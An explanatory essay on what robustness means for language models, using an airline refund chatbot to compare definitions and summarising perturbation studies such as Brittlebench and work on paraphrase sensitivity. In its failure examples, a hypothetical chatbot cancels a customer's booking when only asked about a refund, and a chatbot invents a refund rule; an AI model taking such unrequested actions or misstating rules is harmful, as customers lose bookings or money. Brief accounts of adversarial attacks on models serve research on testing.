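# Robustness in language models: what it means and how it is measured

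## What it means to call a language model robust

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous collection of documents, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and answer questions. People call a model robust if it keeps working as conditions change, for example when customers phrase things oddly, the same request arrives a thousand times, or a case comes up that the training documents barely mention. Researchers, regulators and companies all want robustness, but they mean different things by it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be robust. Yet Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found no parameters, metrics or thresholds in the Act's article on robustness.

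### A chatbot that answers questions about refunds

An airline might use a language model to answer customers in the chat window on its website. The model's input, called the prompt, contains the airline's instructions and refund rules, followed by the customer's message. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for models that act as customer-service agents, includes such rules. Passengers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they may cancel a business ticket for any reason, but an economy ticket only if they have travel insurance that covers the reason. The booking software doesn't check these conditions, so the model has to check them.

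The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This drawing is sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous it is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

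Suppose a model has only two possible continuations, and at temperature $T=1$ the right one has probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, odds of 9 to 1. At $T=0.5$ the odds become 81 to 1, and the wrong continuation appears about once in eighty replies. At $T=2$ the odds fall to 3 to 1, and it appears in a quarter of them. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-ranked token approaches 1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes replies more consistent, which is useful only if the top-ranked answer is right.

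To test the chatbot, the airline would normally run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. Grote, Genin and Sullivan define it more exactly in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If a question $X$ and its correct answer $Y$ are drawn at random from a distribution, meaning a mix of inputs with a frequency for each kind, the accuracy of the model $f$ is the probability that $f(X)=Y$. The model learns from examples from the training distribution, and testers score it on examples from the test distribution. If the two distributions are the same, and nobody used the test questions to choose the model, the score on a large test set is a good estimate of how the model will do on further questions from that mix. Customers may ask a different mix of questions, and then the score is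 no longer guaranteed to be a good estimate.

Say the chatbot scores 95%. All of the following can still happen.

A woman asks a chatbot whether she can get a refund on an uninsured economy ticket she bought three days ago, and it correctly answers no. Her husband asks about the same ticket in different words ("I'd like my money back for this, is that possible?"), and it answers yes. His rewording is a perturbation, which is a change to an input, usually one that should not change the correct answer.

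The model receives another customer's question ten times, with identical text each time. It answers correctly nine times and incorrectly once. Since the input was the same, the difference comes from sampling.

A third customer asks how much she would get back if she cancelled, and the chatbot cancels her booking. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, has a rule against this. The agent must list the details of any action that updates the booking database and get an explicit yes before taking it.

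The last customer asks about a bereavement fare, a rare type of ticket for people travelling after a death in the family, and the chatbot invents a rule. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website made a similar error when it suggested that Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada did not allow that, and the refund dispute became a Canadian small-claims case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The case illustrates this kind of error, regardless of what software produced it.

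The last of these is especially hard to see in the 95% figure. If five in every thousand benchmark questions concern bereavement fares, a chatbot that gets all of them wrong loses half a percentage point.

### How the word reached language models

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) discussed robustness long before today's chatbots. In *Robust Processing of Natural Language* (1995), Menzel wrote that the notion was broad and lacked a precise definition. Menzel described it informally: a small deviation from ideal input should disturb the response only a little, and total failure is acceptable only when the input is badly distorted. The main concerns at the time were misspellings, dialects, noisy rooms and ungrammatical sentences.

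The technical sense that dominates today came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly. For each picture $x$ they searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixel values that would make the network output a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l.$$

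Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labeled every picture "ostrich", though they showed various things. They named such pictures adversarial examples. The errors come from searching deliberately for a harmful change. On handwritten digits, about half of the images were still classified correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, but none were after far smaller adversarial changes. The effect is not limited to the networks of 2013, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

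This is a failure of the network because a change too small to see cannot turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else. NLP researchers borrowed the notion of robustness along with that assumption. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, call the borrowed version a de facto standard. Under it, a model $f$ is robust at an input $x$ if $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. To measure distance between texts, researchers usually turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses lie close together.

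La Malfa and Kwiatkowska show that this definition fits language badly. Most points in a word's neighbourhood in embedding space do not correspond to any word. Swapping words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but never into "an enjoyable thriller". Worse, embeddings often put "good" and "bad" near each other, so the neighbourhood can contain a sentence with the opposite meaning, and a correct model should change its answer for that sentence.

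Because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the question alone and added a distracting sentence to the paragraph that the system had to read. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to Jeff Dean when the added sentence mentioned a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. Those systems are long out of use, but the diagnosis has lasted. They were overstable, meaning that they failed to react to words that changed the meaning, whereas the image networks were oversensitive and reacted to changes that made no difference.

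A refund chatbot can react too much to a small change in a request, or too little. Under the τ-bench rules, an uninsured economy passenger who booked 23 hours ago may cancel, but one who booked 25 hours ago may not. A chatbot that gives both passengers the same answer is stable but wrong about one of them. Requiring small changes in input to produce only small changes in output is therefore a poor definition of robustness for text.

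### What the surveys found

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) analysed 560 papers for *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 of them and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". Their general definition is a model's insensitivity to miscalculations of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. By that definition, none of the four chatbot failures concerns robustness, because the parameters stay the same throughout.

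Surveys of language models have not produced an agreed definition of robustness. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, complain that standard definitions are missing. Their own working definition covers accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness under noise, paraphrase, missing information, shifted data and attack, which is broad enough to include almost any fault in a chatbot.

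Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness with a formula. It is an adjustable weighted sum of the model's error on the original inputs, its error on the perturbed inputs and the distance between the two results, under the worst-case perturbation. Training looks for the parameters that minimize this sum, but the formula includes no threshold at which a model counts as robust. Their term "reliability" is also easy to misread, because they use it for performance on perturbed inputs whose correct answer has changed, while others use it for success every time on tasks that the model is able to do.

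*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses two separate scores, one for resistance to the worst attack in a given family and one for how little the model's output probabilities change when the input changes slightly.

### Accuracy on a different distribution

The simplest common formula comes from Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. A model $f$ learns from pairs of inputs and correct answers $(x,y)$ drawn from a distribution $D$. Testers then draw pairs $(x',y')$ from another distribution, $D' \neq D$, and measure

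$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}\big[f(x')=y'\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the expression is the accuracy on $D'$. Testers can build $D'$ by perturbing ordinary inputs or by collecting inputs that differ naturally, such as questions in another dialect. The formula covers the case of the passengers at 23 and 25 hours because $y'$ can differ from $y$.

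The test $f(x')=y'$ works when the output is a label from a fixed list, and most of its problems arise with open-ended text. A chatbot might reply "Sorry, that ticket can't be refunded" or "Unfortunately your fare is non-refundable", which are equally correct but share hardly a word. A reply can also state the rule correctly and then add a false sentence about deadlines. Wang and colleagues call robustness "less well defined" for generated text because measuring it requires a dependable way to compare two free-form answers. A common substitute is an LLM judge, a second language model used to grade whether the first one's answer is correct. If the judge is wrong, the robustness score mixes the errors of both models.

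The formula also does not account for sampling. It treats $f(x')$ as a single answer, but a chatbot that samples its replies can give different answers to the same prompt. When the customer's question was entered ten times, it got a wrong reply even though $D'$ was equal to $D$.

Nor does the formula distinguish between errors. An unrequested cancellation and a wrong baggage allowance each count as one miss.

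Finally, the result is a level of performance and includes no comparison with a baseline. A chatbot that falls from 95% to 60% when questions are reworded gets the same score as one that scores 60% on both the original and reworded questions. Most people would call only the first chatbot fragile.

### Four slots to fill

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, start from the comparison that Wang's formula lacks. In everyday speech, people call a coffee machine robust without saying what it withstands. But they argue that nobody can test whether a machine-learning model is robust until someone says what it should withstand. Their definition of robustness has four parts.

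The robustness target, $T$, is what should stay stable. It might be a single answer, the average accuracy, or the explanation for an answer. Choosing the target takes thought even when it is plainly "performance". Tamponi and colleagues contrast a child-safety video filter, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. An airline likewise has to decide whether wrongly promising a refund is worse than wrongly refusing one.

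The robustness modifier, $M$, is the thing that changes. Freiesleben and Grote understand the link between modifier and target causally, so a robustness claim is about what would happen to the target if someone set the modifier to a different value. The claim can be true or false even if nobody makes the change. The modifier must come before the target in the chain from data to output, since otherwise changing it could not affect the target.

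The domain, $D_M$, is the set of changes considered (it is unrelated to the $D$ of Wang and colleagues). No target is stable under every possible change, and every model's performance drops on some mix of inputs. A claim of robustness to everything is therefore empty or false, so the model's user has to decide which changes are worth guarding against.

The tolerance, $\alpha_T$, is how much change in the target is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote would set a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

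Put together, $T$ is robust to $M$ if and only if

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M: \quad d_T\big(T,\; T_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T.$$

Here $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, and $d_T$ measures the distance between the target before and after the change. The formula means that no allowed change moves the target further than the tolerance.

The claim must hold for all $m$, so one bad $m$ makes it false, however unlikely that $m$ is. Anyone who cares about typical performance has to define the target as an average, for instance by making $T$ the accuracy over a thousand rewordings instead of the answer to one.

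Because robustness is defined relative to a starting point, a model can be robust and still perform badly. A chatbot that refuses every refund request counts as robust to rewording because its answer never changes. Freiesleben and Grote accept that the definition is relative in this way, but they argue that an analysis of robustness is meaningful only if the model performs well enough under its training conditions. So every claim of robustness needs an accompanying measure of how good the target was to begin with.

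Freiesleben and Grote had in mind models that map an input to a prediction, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray, but the slots carry over to the chatbot. One reasonable way to fill them is this:

| Failure | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer flips when the husband rewords the question | The verdict on one refund request | The wording | Rewordings that ask the same thing | No change of verdict; the phrasing may vary |
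| One run in ten goes wrong | Success on one request | The random draws in sampling | Ten runs of an identical prompt at a fixed temperature | No failed run |
| The chatbot cancels a booking unasked | The cost of the worst action in a conversation | What the customer types | Every conversation that the airline can expect, hostile ones included | A small sum, far below the price of a lost flight |
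| The chatbot mishandles the bereavement fare | Average accuracy | The mix of questions | Mixes in which rare fares are common | Five percentage points below accuracy on the ordinary mix |

A different airline could choose each entry differently. It might allow one failed run in a hundred, which is a weaker requirement than success every time. (Testers who want the strict version measure pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed.) It might also leave hostile customers out of the domain because only staff use its chatbot. The two airlines could then test the same model and correctly report opposite results.

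The table separates the complaint "the chatbot is not robust" into four claims, each supported by different evidence. Their distances are also in different units. A verdict either flips or doesn't, a cancellation costs money, and accuracy changes by percentage points. Combining these into a single robustness score would require weighting them against each other, and the choice of weights would be a matter of opinion.

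These failures also have different fixes. Lowering the temperature makes the ten runs agree more often but doesn't make the husband's answer match his wife's. A confirmation button in the booking software would stop the unrequested cancellation even if the model didn't change. Training on more bereavement cases should help with bereavement fares, but there is no obvious reason it would help with the other failures.

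### One concept or several

Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations of why research on robustness is so fragmented. The first, which they call "variety of purposes" and accept, is that people want different kinds of robustness because they use models for different things. For example, deliberate attacks matter to people who build self-driving cars but hardly at all to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus.

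"Categorical heterogeneity" is the idea that "robustness" covers unrelated phenomena, so no unified theory of it can succeed. Freiesleben and Grote reject this idea by offering such a theory. On their definition, one thing should stay stable while another changes. This covers adversarial attacks, natural changes in the data, and changes caused by the model's own use, as when loan applicants learn to game a credit score.

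"Reducibility" is the suspicion that robustness is an old concept under a new name, and here they go through the candidates one by one.

Generalization in the standard sense means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A robust model needs this, but it assumes that the distribution doesn't change. Generalization to other distributions is closer to what robustness means, but Freiesleben and Grote object that this phrase doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. They also object that it covers only performance, whereas explanations and single predictions can be robust too.

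Extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the training data, assumes that the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed. Robustness also covers cases where that relation changes. For example, if an airline cuts its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, the correct answers to some customer questions change, and an assessment of its chatbot's robustness can include whether the chatbot gives the new answers.

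The closest competing concept is uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result might be off. It weights each scenario by its probability, so a very rare disaster barely affects the estimate. Under the definition of robustness, every scenario in the domain counts equally, and the answer is yes or no.

The case against reducibility is good, but the case against heterogeneity is weaker than it looks. A definition with four blanks fits many things, and things that share a form need not share a cause. Evidence available when Freiesleben and Grote wrote already supported this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of image models by Taori and others, in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, though both kinds fit the schema. The schema gives researchers a common way to state their claims, but they still have to measure whether success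 on one claim predicts success on another. If the airline's supplier shows that the chatbot's verdicts don't change with rewording, the airline still has to test the chatbot on bereavement fares.

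## Robustness as the same answer when only the wording changes

If a husband and wife ask an airline's chatbot about the same ticket in different words, they should get the same answer. Many researchers use "robustness" to mean this consistency when only the wording changes.

One argument for this view is that inconsistent answers suggest a lack of understanding. A clerk who knows the refund rule gives the same answer to "Can I get a refund?" and "I'd like my money back", because both make the same request. If a model's answer changes between the two, it depends on something other than what the customer wants. A correct answer to one wording is then weak evidence that the model can apply the rule.

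The other argument concerns the user and doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. A customer who sends one message and gets one reply can't tell whether a different phrasing would have produced a different answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that people phrase things differently depending on their dialect, culture and command of the language, so a chatbot that is sensitive to phrasing may unfairly serve some of them worse than others.

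The airline could tell customers how to phrase questions if anyone knew what makes a phrasing work. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features that matter in prompts that tell a language model to grade answers. It sorted 50 prompts by six features, including their length, their syntax and the role they gave the model. None of the features predicted agreement between different models' grades any better than a random grouping of the prompts. The study measured agreement instead of accuracy and didn't test customer questions, so it only hints that wordings that work well are hard to identify in advance.

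### From word swaps to rules of language

The definition that NLP borrowed from image recognition covers every point near the input, including the many that aren't words. The obvious repair is to check only the points that are. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call the result local discrete robustness. If $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of the text $x$, and $W$ is the set of points that correspond to real sequences of words, the model must satisfy

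$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for all } x'\in B_\epsilon(x)\cap W.$$

Swapping words for near neighbours must not change the label. "Local" means the claim concerns one input. A model that passes the original test also passes this one, which checks fewer points, but a model can pass this one and fail the original. The list of texts to check is now finite, but a ten-word sentence with five permitted substitutes for each word still has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million.

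The repair doesn't fix the more serious faults, which are that swaps miss most paraphrases and can reverse a sentence's meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska add that rare words and constructions, taken together, are unusually common in language, so the rewordings that swaps miss are more than a few odd cases.

Their own proposal, semantic robustness, replaces the neighbourhood with a linguistic rule $R$. The rule takes a text $s$ and produces a set $S'$ of new texts that still pose the same task. An oracle, meaning an imagined judge who is never wrong, rejects any text that doesn't. For example, if the task is to say whether a film review is positive, the oracle rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto. Let $p$ be the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the texts that the rule produces. The model is semantically robust to $R$ at $s$ if

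$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[p'] \ge p-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. A model is semantically robust in the global sense if this holds across a whole test set.

Semantic robustness also differs from local robustness in using an average, so a model can fail on one rewording and still count as robust. It allows rules that change the correct answer, so it measures whether the model's answers stay correct rather than whether they stay the same, as local robustness does. One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's rules is negation, which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". A model that keeps its original label after this edit gets the new text wrong.

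No real oracle exists, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska rely on human judgment instead, and recent studies mostly use an LLM judge with people checking a sample. The human check matters because Wang and colleagues cite research in which many supposedly harmless edits either changed the correct answer or left human raters disagreeing about what it was. A model that changes its answer after such an edit may be right to do so.

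### What testers change in a prompt

A chatbot's prompt has more parts than the single text a film-review classifier reads, and testers have tried altering most of them. The question "Can I cancel my economy ticket for a refund?" might become any of the following.

| Kind of perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Can I cancle my econ omy ticket for a refund?" |
| Padding | The same question with five quotation marks at each end |
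| Added context | "I'm a nurse and I've had a long week. Can I cancel my economy ticket for a refund?" |
| Paraphrase | "Could I get my money back on an economy ticket if I cancelled?" |
| Option order | "(A) No (B) Yes" after the question, where it used to be "(A) Yes (B) No" |

When a test changes the order of multiple-choice options, scoring has to compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. If a tester swaps options A and C, a model that replies "A" both times has changed its answer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with survey questions, in which every model remained sensitive to option order and to paraphrase.

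In the most famous result in this area, Sclar and others (2023) changed only details of prompt formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and accuracy moved by as much as 76 percentage points, according to Faghih and colleagues. That was the extreme case among models that are now outdated, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But small edits can still change a model's answer. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, changed the question in multiple-choice science problems and kept the answer options exactly the same. It lists twelve cases in which an edit that a person could make by accident turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

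### How to measure sensitivity to wording

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes between the original and the altered version, whether or not either answer is correct. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had a flip rate of about 19.5% under one kind of edit, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. More of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips were from a correct answer to a wrong one, while more of Qwen2.5-7B's were from one wrong answer to another.

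Testers who care about accuracy usually report the drop from the clean score, which is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the altered ones. If they try several alterations, they can also report the range between the best and worst scores, which can differ noticeably from the drop. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that padding questions with quotation marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.6% to 76.8%, while padding them with spaces raised it to 80.1%. The drop with quotation marks was just under 2 points, and the range was 3.3 points.

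Drop and range both compare averages, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Suppose a model answers one of two questions correctly only in formal wording and the other only in casual wording. It scores 50% in both styles, so the drop and the range are zero, even though its answers to both questions change with the wording.

Testers have to track each question across its wordings to see this kind of instability. All-wordings accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording, and any-wording accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one. These measures resemble pass^k and pass@k, except that the wording varies instead of the random draw. Both depend heavily on the number of wordings, so figures from studies that use different numbers aren't comparable. For example, a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly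 would get two out of two right about 90% of the time, but ten out of ten only about 60% of the time.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Imagine a grid with a row for each question, or item, and a column for each wording. The entry $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings on which it gets item $i$ right. Then

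$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

The item part is large when the model consistently answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly across wordings, and the prompt part is large when it answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across benchmarks before dividing.

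Take four items that a model answers correctly on 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of wordings.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 | 0.625 |
| All-wordings accuracy | 2 items of 4 | 0.50 |
| Any-wording accuracy | 3 items of 4 | 0.75 |
| Item variance | (0.375² + 0.375² + 0.125² + 0.625²) / 4 | 0.172 |
| Prompt variance | (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 | 0.0625 |
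| Brittleness | 0.0625 / (0.172 + 0.0625) | about 27% |

An ordinary benchmark has one wording per item, so the same model can get different scores depending on which wordings are chosen. If the third item happens to use a wording that the model answers correctly, the model scores 0.75, and rewording seems to lower its score by 12.5 points on average. If the item uses a wording that the model gets wrong, the model scores 0.50, and rewording seems to raise its score by the same amount.

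Brittleness can rise when a model improves, even if none of its answers become less stable. Suppose the developers improve the model in the example so that it answers the fourth item correctly in every wording. Mean accuracy rises to 0.875 and all-wordings accuracy to 0.75. The prompt variance is still 0.0625, because the third item is as unstable as before, but the item variance shrinks to 0.047, so brittleness rises from 27% to 57%. A model that guesses at random on every item also has almost no item variance, so its brittleness is close to 100%. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

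### What Brittlebench found

Brittlebench applies 15 perturbations, in four groups, to existing benchmarks. The word-level group contains typos, deleted function words, stray spaces, and split and merged words. The padding group adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends. The augmentation group adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. The last group contains three styles of paraphrase, all of which GPT-4o wrote.

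Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, academic subjects, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits and found that five had lost information needed for the answer. In one of the five, the edit had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

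The table gives the clean accuracy in percent and, for each group of perturbations, the drop in percentage points under the most harmful one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
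| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise hurts every model by a similar amount, while the effect of padding varies enormously between models. The word-level figures should be discounted somewhat because that group has six perturbations and the others have three, so its worst case has more chances to be bad. The noise is also heavier than most customers would produce, since the software gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default.

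Paraphrase, which comes closest to what the husband and wife did, hardly changes the average for any model except GPT-5. The size of GPT-5's change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them into standard language. If so, paraphrases written by people would be a harder test.

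Adding five quotation marks at each end of the question caused the largest drop in the table, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included solved examples, the same padding cut the score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score higher than 10.7%, so part of the loss may come from replies that the scoring software couldn't read.

A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in 63% of cases. This figure counts even a swap between two nearly tied models, so rank correlation better shows how much the ranking changed. It equals 1 when two rankings match, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers it to 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so the order barely changed. It was only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63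 for line breaks, so the order changed substantially.

Differences between prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so these shares include some randomness from sampling and are upper bounds. On the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, the share exceeded half. They interpret this as a sign of saturation, meaning that most models now know the material about equally well but still differ in their sensitivity to wording. Saturation could explain the high shares, but so could guessing, and weaker models guess a lot on GPQA, a hard test of graduate-level science.

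Models sometimes fail on an edited prompt even though they know how to solve the problem. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits to the prompts lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to under 1%. The model copied the prompts' broken spelling into its code, writing things like "return numbe r". The logic was often intact, but the user would still have a program that doesn't run.

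Romanou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning before answering. This raised accuracy in general but did little to keep it stable when the wording changed. Under three of the most harmful word-level edits, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Brittlebench mostly measures averages, which make paraphrasing look harmless. Faghih and colleagues tracked individual questions and reached a different conclusion. They tested 13 models on questions that require free-form answers, drawn from two factual datasets (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500).

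GPT-4.1-mini wrote their paraphrases from instructions such as "reorder the clauses" or "make it polite". They threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. An LLM judge had to confirm that the two questions meant the same thing, and a second program had to find that each implied the other. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with this procedure 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models answered with sampling turned off, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

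Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed much more. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wordings and 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict across all wordings of each question. The scores matched because gains and losses cancelled out, even though the majority verdict differed from the original one for 23% of the questions.

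The four kinds of accuracy came out in a consistent order: all-wordings accuracy at the bottom, original and average accuracy close together in the middle, and any-wording accuracy at the top. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | All wordings | Original | Average | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 |
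| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 31.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 69.8 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |

Most of this ordering is guaranteed. The original is one of the wordings, so a model can't get every wording right more often than it gets the original right. The experiment shows how large the gaps are and how close the two middle figures are. Because those two are close, a score on one wording is a fair estimate of average accuracy, which is reassuring for ordinary benchmarks. The gaps are still a problem for the customer. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly as written, but only 59% correctly in every wording.

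The results for mathematics are harder to use because the paper reports GPT-4.1's all-wordings accuracy on GSM8K as 70% in one table and 87% in another.

Faghih and colleagues call any-wording accuracy "latent" knowledge because, they argue, nobody answers an open question correctly by luck. This is plausible for a question about an obscure date but less convincing for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a common misconception and may have only two or three natural answers. The paper's headline figures also include harmless changes. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 1.7B's answers received more than one kind of verdict on 47% of the questions, but it got only 2.4% of the questions right in even one wording. Almost all of its flips were between a wrong answer and declining to answer. The most relevant figure for a customer is how often a correct answer is lost. Of the SimpleQA questions GPT-4o had answered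 correctly, it failed to answer 32% correctly in most wordings. The figure was 11% for GPT-4.1, and only 2% on the school mathematics of GSM8K.

A model that answers a question correctly under only some wordings might do better if it first rewords the question itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA. Six of seven models gave more correct answers after writing their own paraphrases, though the gains were at most about three percentage points. GPT-3.5 went from 9% to 12% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined to answer less often.

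Newer models show the same cancelling when the question stays fixed and only irrelevant text is added before it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without, and subtracted the differences that sampling alone would produce. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, the average of $\Delta_i$ is the usual change in accuracy, and the average of $|\Delta_i|$ measures instability in both directions.

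When gibberish was placed before the questions, the average accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by less than one point on every benchmark, but it fell by 4 to 12 points on the tenth of questions that the gibberish affected most. On GPQA, the accuracy of Mistral-Large-3 fell by 3 points on average and by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth, while gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points.

These results support the claim that users can't know which wording will work best. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the questions where rewording hurt one model's performance had no correlation with those where it hurt another's, so a list of risky questions compiled for one model would not help with its replacement. Rewording affected ambiguous questions no more than clear ones. A model's uncertainty about a question helped somewhat to predict whether its answer would change, but not whether the change would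 be for better or worse.

### When the answer ought to change

The main objection to this view is that a model can easily give the same answer every time without being right, as the chatbot that refuses every refund does. All-wordings accuracy addresses that case by giving credit only for right answers, but it can still miss a model that ignores details. Every perturbation so far was meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that always answers the most common version of a question could pass all of these tests.

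Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, showed that models can keep answering the original question after a small edit changes its meaning. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and reversed a crucial word, for instance by changing "max" to "min". They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write programs for the edited problems, then ran the programs on the tests for the original problems. A program that passed had solved the original problem instead of the edited one. Only 54% of the programs failed. Ismailov and Asanova count these as adapting to the edit, but some may have been broken, since the models also failed 8 to 15% of the problems before any edit.

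They also deleted 90% of the text of each problem, and 85% of the programs still passed. Ismailov and Asanova call this robustness where there should be failure. This case is less clear-cut, because the function's name remained, and a descriptive name can nearly state the problem. When they replaced the name with a neutral word, the median pass rate was 65%. A person might also guess the task from the function's name, but should not compute a maximum after reading "min".

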